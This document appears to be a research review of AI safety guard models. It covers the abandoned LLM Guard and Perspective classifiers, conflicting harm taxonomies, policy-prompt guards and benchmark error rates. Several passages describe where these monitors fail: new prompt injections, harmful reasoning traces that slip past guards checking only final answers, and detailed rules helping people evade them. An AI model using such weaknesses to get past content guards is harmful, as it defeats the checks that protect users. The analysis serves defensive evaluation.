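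Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* documentation names the model behind LLM Guard's scanner as one from the company Unitary. The model is part of Detoxify, a family of classifiers that Unitary trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so a publisher who moved from Perspective to this scanner would still be relying on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. LLM Guard uses the Hugging Face copy of the model. Unitary warns in its *unbiased-toxic-roberta* model card that the Hugging Face copies give different results from its own Detoxify software, where it keeps the most up-to-date models.

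Protect AI published the last version of the toolkit, 0.3.16, on 19 May 2025. On 22 July, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI. The code was still changing in October 2025, but no new version followed.

Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for the company Grepture, that the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. The exact date comes only from this post, and Grepture sells a competing product. Cankurt also lists the repository as archived in *LLM Guard*, a directory entry updated on 25 October 2026, and relays Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintains the project or its models on Hugging Face.

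Protect AI's reasons for stopping are less clear. Ben blames a change of priorities after the purchase, but that only partly fits the timeline, since the last release came before the deal closed. The developers may have been busy with preparations for the sale, or they may already have been losing interest. Neither Ben nor Cankurt quotes an explanation from the company.

Deployers can easily miss the change because the toolkit still installs with the usual command. In *LLM Guard*, the description that accompanied the final release, Protect AI tells users that "we're constantly improving and updating the repository". Many deployers were not using the final version. Older versions made up 39% of downloads in one three-month period, according to pepy.tech's *llm-guard* download counts, although these include automated installations.

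### What a frozen classifier misses

Ben warns that an abandoned security toolkit gets worse because nobody fixes security holes in it or in the libraries it depends on, adds rules for new formats of passwords and access keys, or trains its classifiers on new attacks. Grepture profits from such warnings, but the first has proved correct. Volunteers who continued the project have since had to update two of the toolkit's libraries because of security flaws.

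The warning about new attacks is reasonable, but there is less direct evidence for it. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports the prompt-injection classifier's results on the evaluation set used during training and on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training.

| | Evaluation set | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.93% | 95.25% |
| Recall | 99.94% | 99.74% |
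| Precision | 99.92% | 91.59% |

On the unfamiliar prompts, the classifier still caught nearly every attack, but about one in twelve of the prompts it flagged was harmless. This drop in accuracy shows how much the first set of figures depended on familiar data. How the classifier handles attacks invented after 2024, the year Protect AI released it, remains unclear from these results. Testing it on recent attacks every few months would show how quickly its accuracy declines.

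The model had some limits from the start. Protect AI states that it works only in English, does not detect jailbreaks and produces false alarms on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Without a maintainer, users can no longer hope for a version that removes these limits, so they have to add other tools or do the work themselves.

### Repairs by other developers

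LLM Guard's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, and several people have done so. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* page describes the most active copy, or fork. The fork's maintainers have updated the two insecure libraries, made the toolkit work with newer versions of Python, and fixed faults in three scanners, including one that affected how the prompt-injection scanner started up.

The fork's maintainers list no retrained classifiers, so the scanner apparently still uses Protect AI's 2024 model. They have added one new detector, with more than ten built-in patterns for threats to AI agents. Such patterns are quick to write and easy to check, but they match only the threats their authors thought of. A retrained classifier might also recognise variations on those threats.

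Other developers repackaged the tools without improving what they detect. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) shrinks the prompt-injection classifier from 467 to 233 megabytes so that it runs faster. HikmaAI says it did not retrain the model. Akto put its own copy of the toolkit on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, in November 2025 and updated it in December, months before the archiving.

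At least one outsider retrained the classifier. astoreyai built *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* by training Protect AI's weights further on 546 examples, which took 56 seconds on an ordinary processor. But the developer had only 116 examples for testing, far too few to show whether the new version catches attacks that the old one missed.

Good training examples are harder to obtain than computing power. Protect AI assembled the classifier's training set from 22 public datasets, but the model card names only seven of them. Protect AI also added its own attacks, based on research papers, security competitions and feedback from LLM Guard's users. Its Hugging Face page lists 26 models and no public datasets. Anyone who wants to retrain the classifier properly has to rebuild that collection and then add newer attacks. The user feedback will be especially hard to replace because it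 came from a community that Protect AI had built around the original project.

### Closed services and open weights after withdrawal

The two withdrawals leave users with different options.

| | Perspective API | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring new text | Impossible after 31 December 2026 | Still possible on the user's own machines |
| Repeating an old result | Impossible, though the archive has 2026 scores for some texts | Possible with the same version of the code and models |
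| Fixing faults | Only Jigsaw could | Anyone may |
| Retraining | Only Jigsaw could | Anyone may, with their own examples |

Open weights helped LLM Guard's users, who have time to choose a replacement and have already received fixes from people with no connection to Protect AI. Perspective's users have to stop using it by a date Jigsaw chose.

A sudden stop has the advantage that deployers notice it. When Perspective closes, software that depends on it will stop receiving scores. A forum whose software treats a missing score as harmless would publish every comment unchecked, but its moderators would probably soon see the difference. An abandoned classifier, by contrast, keeps returning verdicts that look as confident as before, so if it starts to miss new attacks, a deployer may find out only after one succeeds.

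These two cases show that heavy use and a wealthy owner do not guarantee continued maintenance. Google could have afforded to keep Perspective running, and Palo Alto Networks could have paid for work on LLM Guard. Two cases cannot show how often maintainers abandon safety classifiers, or whether closed services are more likely to disappear than open projects. They also cannot isolate the effect of open weights, because the tools differed in purpose, size and type of user as well.

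They also show the limits of releasing weights. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, and point out that Meta transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the consortium MLCommons instead of closing it. If Jigsaw released Perspective's models without such a transfer, researchers could repeat their old measurements and study the biases they could not explain. But Perspective, like LLM Guard, would become more outdated until someone retrained its models.

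## Taxonomy documents: how harm categories are decided

A developer who takes over an abandoned classifier also inherits its definition of harm, including decisions about whether swearing or medical advice counts as harmful. The taxonomy documents that developers publish with their guard models show who made some of these decisions. Meta wrote its first list of categories itself and later adopted one from a committee. Some newer guards have no fixed list, so each deployer supplies the rules.

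*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) reviews harm taxonomies made for testing AI models. Almost all of them drew on earlier research, practitioners' experience and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Their developers all chose the categories first, then found or wrote prompts to fit. The alternative is to let testers describe whatever problems they find and then sort the descriptions into categories, which is more likely to capture harms that nobody expected.

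### Lists written by companies

| List | Categories |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 2023 | Violence and hate; sexual content; guns and illegal weapons; regulated or controlled substances; suicide and self-harm; criminal planning |
| ShieldGemma, 2024 | Sexually explicit information; hate speech; dangerous content; harassment; violence; obscenity and profanity |
| Qwen3Guard, 2025 | Violence; non-violent illegal acts; sexual content; personal information; suicide and self-harm; unethical acts; politically sensitive topics; copyright violation; jailbreaks (prompts only) |
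| MLCommons version 1.0, 2024 | Violent crimes; nonviolent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy; specialised advice; sexual content |

Inan and colleagues wrote Meta's first list of harm categories because "there is no one standard". They called it a sample taxonomy, built from risks that developers commonly considered. Meta's in-house red team then used the list to label 13,997 prompts, each with a response. The model had far fewer examples of some categories to learn from, with 89 prompts under suicide and self-harm and 3,915 under criminal planning.

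The self-harm rule was also strict. If a user expressed an intention to harm themselves, the rule counted any reply without links to health resources as harmful, even an entirely supportive one. Every deployer who used the default list applied this rule, which is partly a clinical judgment.

Google's list has a category for profanity, which Meta's does not. *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports that Google generated synthetic training examples, all in English, for only four of the six categories. The test data contained 40 examples of obscenity and 70 of violence. Google reported no accuracy results for either, so a deployer who wants to filter swearing can use Google's definition but has no reported error rate.

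The Qwen Team at Alibaba included "politically sensitive topics" as a harm category but defined it more narrowly than the name suggests, as deliberate and demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's own Chinese test of such prompts, its largest guard model had an F1 of 0.886 and Llama Guard 4 had 0.189. Meta had not trained Llama Guard 4 on a category like this, so the gap mostly reflects a difference in what the models were trained to flag. Outsiders would have to read the test's labels to find out whether the team kept to its narrow definition or also marked criticism of a government as harmful.

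Other Chinese rules differ more from Meta's. *Libra* (2025), a paper on a guard model for Chinese content, includes a safety rule to stay out of moral debates and avoid value judgments. A chatbot that argued against eating meat would break that rule but none of Meta's.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team found examples for Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", by splitting its training data in half. It trained two models on each half, one inclined to answer "safe" and one "unsafe", and had them label the other half. The team labeled an item "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

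This method finds borderline items among more than a million examples with little effort, but it only measures disagreement between versions of one company's classifier. If all the original labels reflected the same view of what counts as a religious insult, for example, both versions would learn that view and give the same labels, even where people in different countries would disagree.

### The MLCommons committee

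MLCommons set out to supply the missing standard. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe making a first version in 10 weeks. A few of them did most of the drafting and took comments at the working group's weekly meetings. They also reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group.

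The draft had 13 hazard categories. To qualify, a hazard had to involve activity widely recognised as illegal or pose especially serious risks to society or individuals. The assumed user was an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English.

The consultation was narrow. Of the nine outside organisations thanked by name for their help, eight are based in Britain, including the media regulator Ofcom and the Antisemitism Policy Trust. The ninth, Thorn, is an American child-protection organisation.

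Version 1.0 followed in December 2024 as AILuminate. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone could join the working group and that it chose the hazards by consensus, but that most participants were researchers and engineers. AIwire (2024) named Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the participants, alongside universities and civil society representatives. Companies therefore helped to write the rules of a benchmark that could grade their own chatbots.

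They also had practical experience of applying such rules, and the result is more exact than the company lists. For every hazard, the group spelled out what a chatbot may and may not say. For instance, a chatbot must not encourage a bank robbery, but a character in a story it writes may urge an accomplice to commit one. The group also marked sexual content and specialised advice as contextual hazards, which a deployer can switch off if they don't matter for its product.

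### How Meta adapted the committee's list

The company and committee routes overlapped from the start. Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine of Meta co-wrote both the original Llama Guard paper and the MLCommons draft. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on 16 April that MLCommons was using Llama Guard, adapted to the new categories, to grade chatbots' answers. *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024), a hosting company's page, dates Llama Guard 2 to 17 April and says it has 11 categories aligned with the MLCommons list.

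This arrangement spread the list quickly, but it also let one company's interpretation of the categories influence both the test and the guards. For version 1.0, MLCommons replaced the single grader with several models that judge each answer together, partly to avoid favouring any developer's systems.

With Llama Guard 3, Meta covered all 13 categories of the draft and added a fourteenth, for attempts to abuse the tool that lets a chatbot run code. Mozilla.ai's documentation mistakenly describes all 14 as MLCommons categories.

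Llama Guard 4 came out four months after version 1.0 but kept the draft's 13 categories, plus Meta's own. The two lists now differ in ways that a deployer could easily miss. MLCommons moved elections into specialised advice, where a chatbot may answer as long as it adds a disclaimer, and graders ignore whether the answer is true. Meta kept a separate elections category that covers only false information. This can produce opposite verdicts:

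| Chatbot's reply about an election | MLCommons version 1.0 | Llama Guard 4's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct closing time for the polls, no disclaimer | Unacceptable | Safe |
| Wrong closing time, with advice to check it | Acceptable | Unsafe |

The difference on medical advice is simpler. Under version 1.0, a chatbot can suggest a painkiller dose if it tells the user to consult a professional, but Meta's definition covers specialised medical advice with or without a disclaimer.

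The MLCommons draft listed prostitution among sex-related crimes, but version 1.0 does not name it. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 still names it, although prostitution is legal in countries such as Germany and New Zealand. If a health service for sex workers in one of those countries used the model, it would have to rewrite the category or accept false alarms.

MLCommons also wrote its definitions for chatbots' responses, and its annotators do not judge the prompts. Deployers can use Llama Guard 4 on both prompts and responses, but a definition that covers responses encouraging self-harm gives little guidance on a prompt from someone asking for help.

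### One remark, three verdicts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of estate agents, and it replies, "Estate agents are lying bastards." Applying the written definitions gives these verdicts.

| Taxonomy | Relevant rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons version 1.0 | Hate covers sensitive personal characteristics. Demeaning people for their profession is acceptable. | Acceptable |
| ShieldGemma | Obscenity and profanity covers vulgar language. | Violation |
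| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts covers insults and offensive language. | Unsafe or controversial |

The remark is the same in every row. If the chatbot had called estate agents liars without swearing, Google's profanity rule would not apply. The remark would probably pass, because Google's hate rule covers protected groups and its harassment rule covers attacks on an individual. It would still be an insult under Alibaba's list, but if Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial", the outcome would depend on how the deployer treated that label.

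None of these companies has made an obvious mistake, since a general-purpose assistant can reasonably allow rude opinions about a profession that a homework helper for children can reasonably block.

### Why different lists make scores hard to compare

The people who label a benchmark's examples follow their own taxonomy. If they label the remark about estate agents as harmful, a guard that correctly applies the MLCommons rules loses a point. Its final score therefore combines differences between taxonomies with real mistakes.

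In the Llama Guard 4 model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, Meta gives this as its reason for not comparing the model with competitors' models. Cruz Filho and colleagues likewise say they could not directly compare their small classifiers with several other guards. They had grouped the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories, for example by merging hate with defamation. A score for a merged category does not measure how well a classifier detects each hazard in it.

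Researchers can work around differences in harm categories, but each method changes what the test measures. Inan and colleagues sometimes ignored categories and checked only whether a tool flagged an item for any reason. When they compared single categories, they tested competing services without the harmful items from all other categories. This avoided penalising a service for having different labels but removed some of the hardest cases, and they acknowledge that the results may look too good.

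Qwen3Guard shows how large the effect can be. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for its largest model with "controversial" counted each way:

| English prompt benchmark | Counted as unsafe | Counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, from NVIDIA | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 0.862 | 0.863 |

The Qwen Team reports an average of 0.900 because it used the better setting for each benchmark. With either setting fixed, the average falls slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard, a competing guard scored without such a choice. A deployer can benefit from the two settings but must choose between them before seeing the answers. *PGuard* (2026), which compares a newer guard with Qwen's, counts "controversial" as unsafe throughout.

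NVIDIA had a similar label, "Needs Caution", in its Aegis data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) describes two versions of Llama Guard that NVIDIA trained on this data, one to treat the label as safe and the other to treat it as unsafe. On a test that counted the label as unsafe, their F1 scores were 0.76 and 0.85 respectively. But both scored 0.941 on a measure that covers every possible threshold, so they were about equally good at ranking messages by risk and differed mainly in their cutoff between safe and unsafe.

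### Rules in the prompt

Policy prompts let the deployer decide what counts as harmful. Mistral AI argues that there is no single correct set of categories to build into a model, because the same text can be acceptable in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. Suppose that a trade forum for estate agents wants to keep out abuse of its members.

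1. The forum's staff write a policy in ordinary language: "Flag posts that insult people because of their job. Allow criticism of particular business practices."
2. When someone posts the remark about lying bastards, the forum's software sends the policy and the post to the model together.
3. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies. It might note that the post attacks a whole profession and mentions no particular practice.
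4. The model gives its conclusion, in this case that the post breaks the policy. The software then hides the post or sends it to a moderator.

If members complain that they can no longer joke about their own work, the staff can add a sentence that allows such jokes. The new rule applies from the next post, without retraining. The model's written reasoning also helps the staff find out why a rule gives wrong results. If the model keeps flagging complaints about fees, for example, its reasoning may show that it applies "insult" too broadly.

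The policy can also cover content that is not usually considered a safety issue. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use a policy to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use one to find fake reviews. OpenAI often launches its own new products with strict policies and adjusts them after seeing the risks in practice.

Shieldstral takes each rule as a yes-or-no question, and each request has three parts. The "instruct" part gives the context and how strict to be, such as "posts on a trade forum; allow blunt language". The "query" is the question, such as "Does this post insult people because of their job?" The "document" is the post. Each request holds only one question, so a forum with six rules has to ask six questions about each post.

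Deployers can also rewrite the categories for Llama Guard, and Meta's documentation shows where to put the new text. Inan and colleagues reported success with policies that the first version was not trained on. Some users had more trouble, including one who opened a Hugging Face discussion titled "Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs", though a single complaint does not show how common the problem was.

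### The teen-safety policies

Many deployers have no policy ready to use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026, the company released policies for services used by teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods.

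In their draft for adults, Vidgen and colleagues left negative body image and fad diets out of the self-harm category. A service for 14-year-olds has good reason to add these topics, and it can do so with a policy prompt instead of a different model.

OpenAI wrote the policies, and two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, helped decide what they should cover and how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI does not mention consulting teenagers, parents or teachers. It published the policies through the ROOST Model Community, where others can suggest changes, translate them or add their own. everyone.ai has written a separate policy on risks such as teenagers relying too heavily on a chatbot.

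### Do policy prompts settle who decides?

Ponak of ROOST calls the spread of policy prompts "pluralism at work", because the makers of a model no longer have to decide what is harmful on everyone else's platforms. A policy prompt lets the estate agents' forum protect its members from insults about their job, which a fixed taxonomy does not. This is an improvement, but it does not by itself make the rules legitimate, meaning that the people subject to them have good reason to accept the process that produced them.

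Policy prompts let the deployer, rather than the model's developer, decide what counts as harmful. The deployer is closer to the users but may be no more accountable to them, and users may never see the policy. For example, a forum's owner could ask members to vote on the rules or could write them alone, and the model would apply either version in the same way.

Small deployers may also copy a default policy, which leaves the choice of harm categories to whoever wrote it. Ponak reports that Shieldstral works better with detailed, explicit policies than with short ones, which puts a volunteer moderator at a disadvantage compared with a company that has a policy team. To address this, ROOST collects well-written example policies, called policy packs, for others to reuse. These save work and probably improve accuracy, but if thousands of services paste in the same pack, the people who wrote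 it will have as much influence as those who write a fixed taxonomy. It is unknown how many deployers copy policies unchanged, but the spread of the MLCommons list makes it plausible that many do.

OpenAI describes its teen policies as a starting point and urges developers to adapt them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media hopes they will set a "safety floor" across the industry. Deployers can serve both aims if they only make the rules stricter, but the aims conflict if, for example, a sex-education service needs to allow something that the default blocks.

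Policy changes are also hard to track. Anyone can edit a policy prompt in seconds, and unless the deployer saves the old text, nobody can later explain why a post allowed in May was forbidden in June. Deployers must therefore pin the version of the policy as well as the model. MLCommons numbers the versions of its list, but OpenAI announced its teen policies without a version number or an update schedule.

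Meta publishes two sets of definitions for Llama Guard 4 that differ in places. The model card defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people because of personal characteristics. The prompt documentation also includes content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". The card includes prostitution among its examples of sex crimes, but the documentation lists lewd conduct instead. A deployer who pastes in the documentation's longer descriptions is therefore using slightly different rules from those in the card.

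OpenAI's own policies are mostly not public. The company says that the teen policies draw on its experience but "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal rules. It also used internal policies to test gpt-oss-safeguard on a set of messages it had labelled in 2022, and had to adapt one of those policies because its rules had changed since then. Outsiders can download the model and the messages, but they cannot repeat the test without the policies. OpenAI may have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing detailed rules can help people evade them, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the rules OpenAI offers to others with the ones it uses internally.

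The hardest question is whether a model follows the policy it receives. Every guard learns some idea of harm in training, and Ponak notes that a model can do well on a benchmark because that idea matches the test's rules. It may then fail when a deployer's rules differ. A forum could check this by giving the model a post that insults someone's job, once under a policy that forbids such insults and once under a policy that allows them. If the verdict stays the same, the model is not following at least one of the policies.

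### Languages, cultures and disagreement

Vidgen and colleagues based their categories on international norms instead of setting them country by country, and acknowledge that nobody had tested whether the categories suited other languages. Version 1.0 applies the same rules everywhere. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists English and French as the languages version 1.1 supports.

The most detailed record of local consultation is for Hindi. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the main suppliers of test prompts had relied on machine translation and a layperson's knowledge of India. MLCommons therefore commissioned Tattle, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers.

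These experts wrote examples for categories that already existed. Their examples can test whether a chatbot recognises an insult that only Hindi speakers would understand, but the experts had no say in whether the list should have a different category. For African languages, the process is at an earlier stage. MLCommons is working with Masakhane, a grassroots research organisation, to find out which languages are ready for a benchmark.

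Wide language coverage can also make a narrow policy harder to notice. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and the Qwen Team produced much of its multilingual training data by translating existing examples into 15 additional languages. Translation lets the model apply Alibaba's rules to a message in Thai, but it adds no information about what Thai speakers consider offensive.

Lists do sometimes expand. The first Llama Guard's examples of personal characteristics that hate speech targets did not include caste, a major basis of discrimination in India, but Llama Guard 4's definition includes it.

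Annotators who share a language and follow the same guidelines still disagree, and developers have to turn their answers into a single label. For ShieldGemma, Google had three people rate each item and used the majority label. NVIDIA also had at least three people label each item in its Aegis data, but Zheng and colleagues, who reused that data, accepted an item as safe only if every annotator called it safe. If two people call a message safe and the third calls it harassment, the message is labelled safe under Google's rule and harmful under Zheng and colleagues' rule. Zheng and colleagues also removed everything labelled "Needs Caution", so they trained their classifier without the cases that annotators had found ambiguous.

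Resolving some disagreements takes more expertise. MLCommons asked psychiatric specialists from Brainstorm, a Stanford mental-health lab, to judge chatbots' replies about suicide, because an ordinary annotator may not recognise a dangerous reply. The specialists developed a method whose first step is to assess how suicidal the user appears to be. MLCommons plans to add the specialists' categories and labels to a later version.

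Publishing each annotator's label, as NVIDIA did with Aegis, helps with disputes about taste or politics, where no specialist can supply the right answer. A deployer can then see which items divided annotators and choose a stricter or looser rule for them.

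## Benchmark comparisons: how often the models are wrong

Researchers measure how often a guard model is wrong by running it on a benchmark, a collection of items already labelled harmful or harmless, and counting the verdicts that differ from the labels. Published results differ widely. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ranked 13th out of 14 guards in one 2026 comparison and sixth out of 18 in another. Gaps this large come mostly from the labels, rules and settings each team chose.

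### Fourteen guards on 79,331 texts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares 14 guards. The test set contains 79,331 English texts drawn from four public datasets, in eight categories such as threats, profanity and self-harm. Of these texts, 54.7% were labelled harmful. The table shows seven of the guards, with false positive rates calculated from the paper's other results.

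| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31.2% | 74.9% | 0.761 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 33.2% | 72.9% | 0.734 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 25.1% | 76.8% | 0.726 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 11.9% | 82.2% | 0.586 |
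| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11.0% | 78.5% | 0.468 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7.2% | 80.7% | 0.380 |

Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful texts, and the two largest guards missed 67% and 75% of them. (A chart in the paper implies higher false positive rates for some guards, such as 27% for Llama Guard 4, but the paper's tables agree with the rates given here.)

Most of the labels came from Perspective, the comment-scoring service that Jigsaw is closing. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 67,521 of the texts, including every harmless one. Harsh and colleagues counted a text from this dataset as harmful if any of its seven Perspective scores was above 0.5. The study therefore largely measures how often each guard agrees with Perspective.

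Many of the texts were also close to the cut-off. According to the paper's counts at different cut-offs, 54% of the "harmless" texts scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and only 21% scored 0.3 or lower. Among the harmful texts from the same dataset, 57% scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A guard whose labels differed from Perspective's on borderline insults would have a high error rate on this benchmark even if it classified every clear case correctly.

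Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of the harmful texts in RealToxicityPrompts, 63% in the human-labelled BeaverTails, and over 92% in both HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist of requests written to be harmful. About 85% of its misses came from RealToxicityPrompts.

Llama Guard's recall on profanity was 12%. A simple explanation is that Meta's taxonomy has no profanity category, so not flagging swearing was correct under that taxonomy. Harsh and colleagues suggest that the model relies on matching keywords, but that is hard to reconcile with the low recall, because keyword matching would have worked well on profanity.

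### Does recall matter most?

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That priority is reasonable for some services, but recall alone is a poor basis for a ranking because a program that flagged everything would have 100% recall. On this benchmark, that program would also have an F1 of 0.71, better than eight of the 14 guards.

Of the top two guards, Qwen3Guard would catch about 67 more harmful texts than Nemotron on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts from this benchmark, but would wrongly flag about 149 more harmless ones. With that even mix, choosing Qwen3Guard would make sense if missing a harmful text were at least 2.2 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Where harmful messages are rare, as on most services, a miss would have to be far worse than that.

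Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* concludes that no single guard is best. It recommends high recall for clinical tools and child safety, and few false alarms for social platforms and creative tools. The company produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, but says it did the analysis independently. Its advice fits the evidence better than always favoring recall, since a writing tool that blocked every murder scene, for example, would lose its users.

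The preference also affects which guard ranks first. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful. They acknowledge that if they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have had a recall of 46.8% and ranked 10th.

They also report that the ranking stays stable when they move the cut-off for Perspective's scores. Qwen3Guard does have the highest recall at every cut-off, but its F1 rank among the 14 falls from first at a cut-off of 0.3 to 10th at 0.7, behind Llama Guard 4.

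### Prompts, reasoning and responses

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be harmful even if the answer is not. In an example from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The chatbot refuses, but its reasoning describes ways to do it. If a service displays the reasoning, a guard that checks only the final answer would let those details through.

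The researchers built a benchmark to test guards at all three stages. They took harmful prompts in English and Chinese from S-Eval, a set of safety tests, and harmless ones from real chatbot conversations. Two ordinary chatbots, and modified copies that rarely refuse, produced reasoning and answers for the 1,993 prompts. Three large language models labelled all of this text by majority vote. People reviewed a label only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support it.

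The 18 guards had an average F1 of 0.758 on prompts, 0.705 on final responses and 0.663 on reasoning. The best guards were much more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter PolyGuard missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. The larger YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. On reasoning, it missed 13.7% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.8% of harmless ones.

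Other guards made mostly one type of error. Llama Guard 2 and both sizes of ShieldGemma had false positive rates far above their miss rates, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly missed harmful content. ShieldGemma's result contradicts the ICLR study, in which the model's 2-billion-parameter version missed more than half the harmful texts and wrongly flagged only 12% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma receives its rules along with each item, so the wording each team used may explain the difference.

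In one error, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. In another, it passed a crude sexual story because the story was written as comedy. A deployer could address the first error by rewriting the policy, but the second is harder to fix because comedy is often a good reason to allow a text.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether guards' explanations pointed to the right evidence by comparing the words in each explanation with the passages that the labelling models had quoted. The best guard scored below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation that correctly paraphrased the harmful passage would also score poorly, so the low scores are weak evidence that the explanations were wrong. The scores do suggest that reviewers cannot rely on the explanations to find the offending words in a long text.

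The evidence on whether larger models perform better is mixed. The ICLR study found almost no relationship between size and recall, but its 14 guards also differed in training data and rules. In TRACE, larger versions from the same family usually did better. PolyGuard's F1 on prompts rose from 0.835 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.912 with 8 billion. But Llama Guard 4 did worse than the smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

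### What a score of 46.3% means

OpenAI's internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). These scores can be lower than the model's accuracy on individual policies.

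Suppose a message breaks a harassment policy but not the policies on violence and self-harm. A model that correctly flags harassment and clears self-harm, but wrongly flags violence, would score two out of three on ordinary accuracy and zero on OpenAI's measure.

Small error rates therefore add up quickly. If a test had five policies, and a model judged each one correctly 86% of the time with errors independent of each other, it would get all five right on 47% of items. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot convert the 46.3% figure into an error rate for a single policy.

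The score is more useful for comparing models on the same test. OpenAI's internal reasoning guard scored 52.2%, and its much larger GPT-5 model scored 43.2%. The general-purpose models that OpenAI turned into gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32%, so training them as guards helped considerably.

OpenAI reports F1 scores on two public datasets. Both versions scored 0.829 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset. On ToxicChat, a set of questions that people asked an open-source chatbot, the larger version scored 0.793 and the smaller one 0.799. These results don't justify the extra cost of running the larger model.

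OpenAI advises developers to consider training a dedicated classifier for complex risks, since it may still be more accurate. OpenAI gives no scores to support this, but there is some outside evidence. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists an F1 of 0.822 on ToxicChat's test items for a classifier trained on that dataset. The classifier beats gpt-oss-safeguard by only two or three points, and it has the advantage of training on similar items.

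The argument for gpt-oss-safeguard is that deployers can change its rules, so its accuracy under changed rules matters more than its accuracy under fixed ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports a test in which the researchers widened or narrowed existing harm categories. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 95% of the items that broke the revised rules (recall), but only 52% of its flags were correct (precision). Alibaba's own guard, which had been trained on such rule changes, had 89% recall and 65% precision. A general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did about as well, with 96% recall and 64% precision. All three would need supervision after a policy change.

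### Why rankings disagree

The table compares F1 scores for the same guards on three sets of prompts. The last column averages the ten general prompt benchmarks in *YuFeng-XGuard*.

| Guard | ICLR study | TRACE | Ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 0.756 | 0.883 | 0.774 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 0.734 | 0.864 | 0.766 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 0.380 | 0.870 | 0.772 |
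| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.468 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

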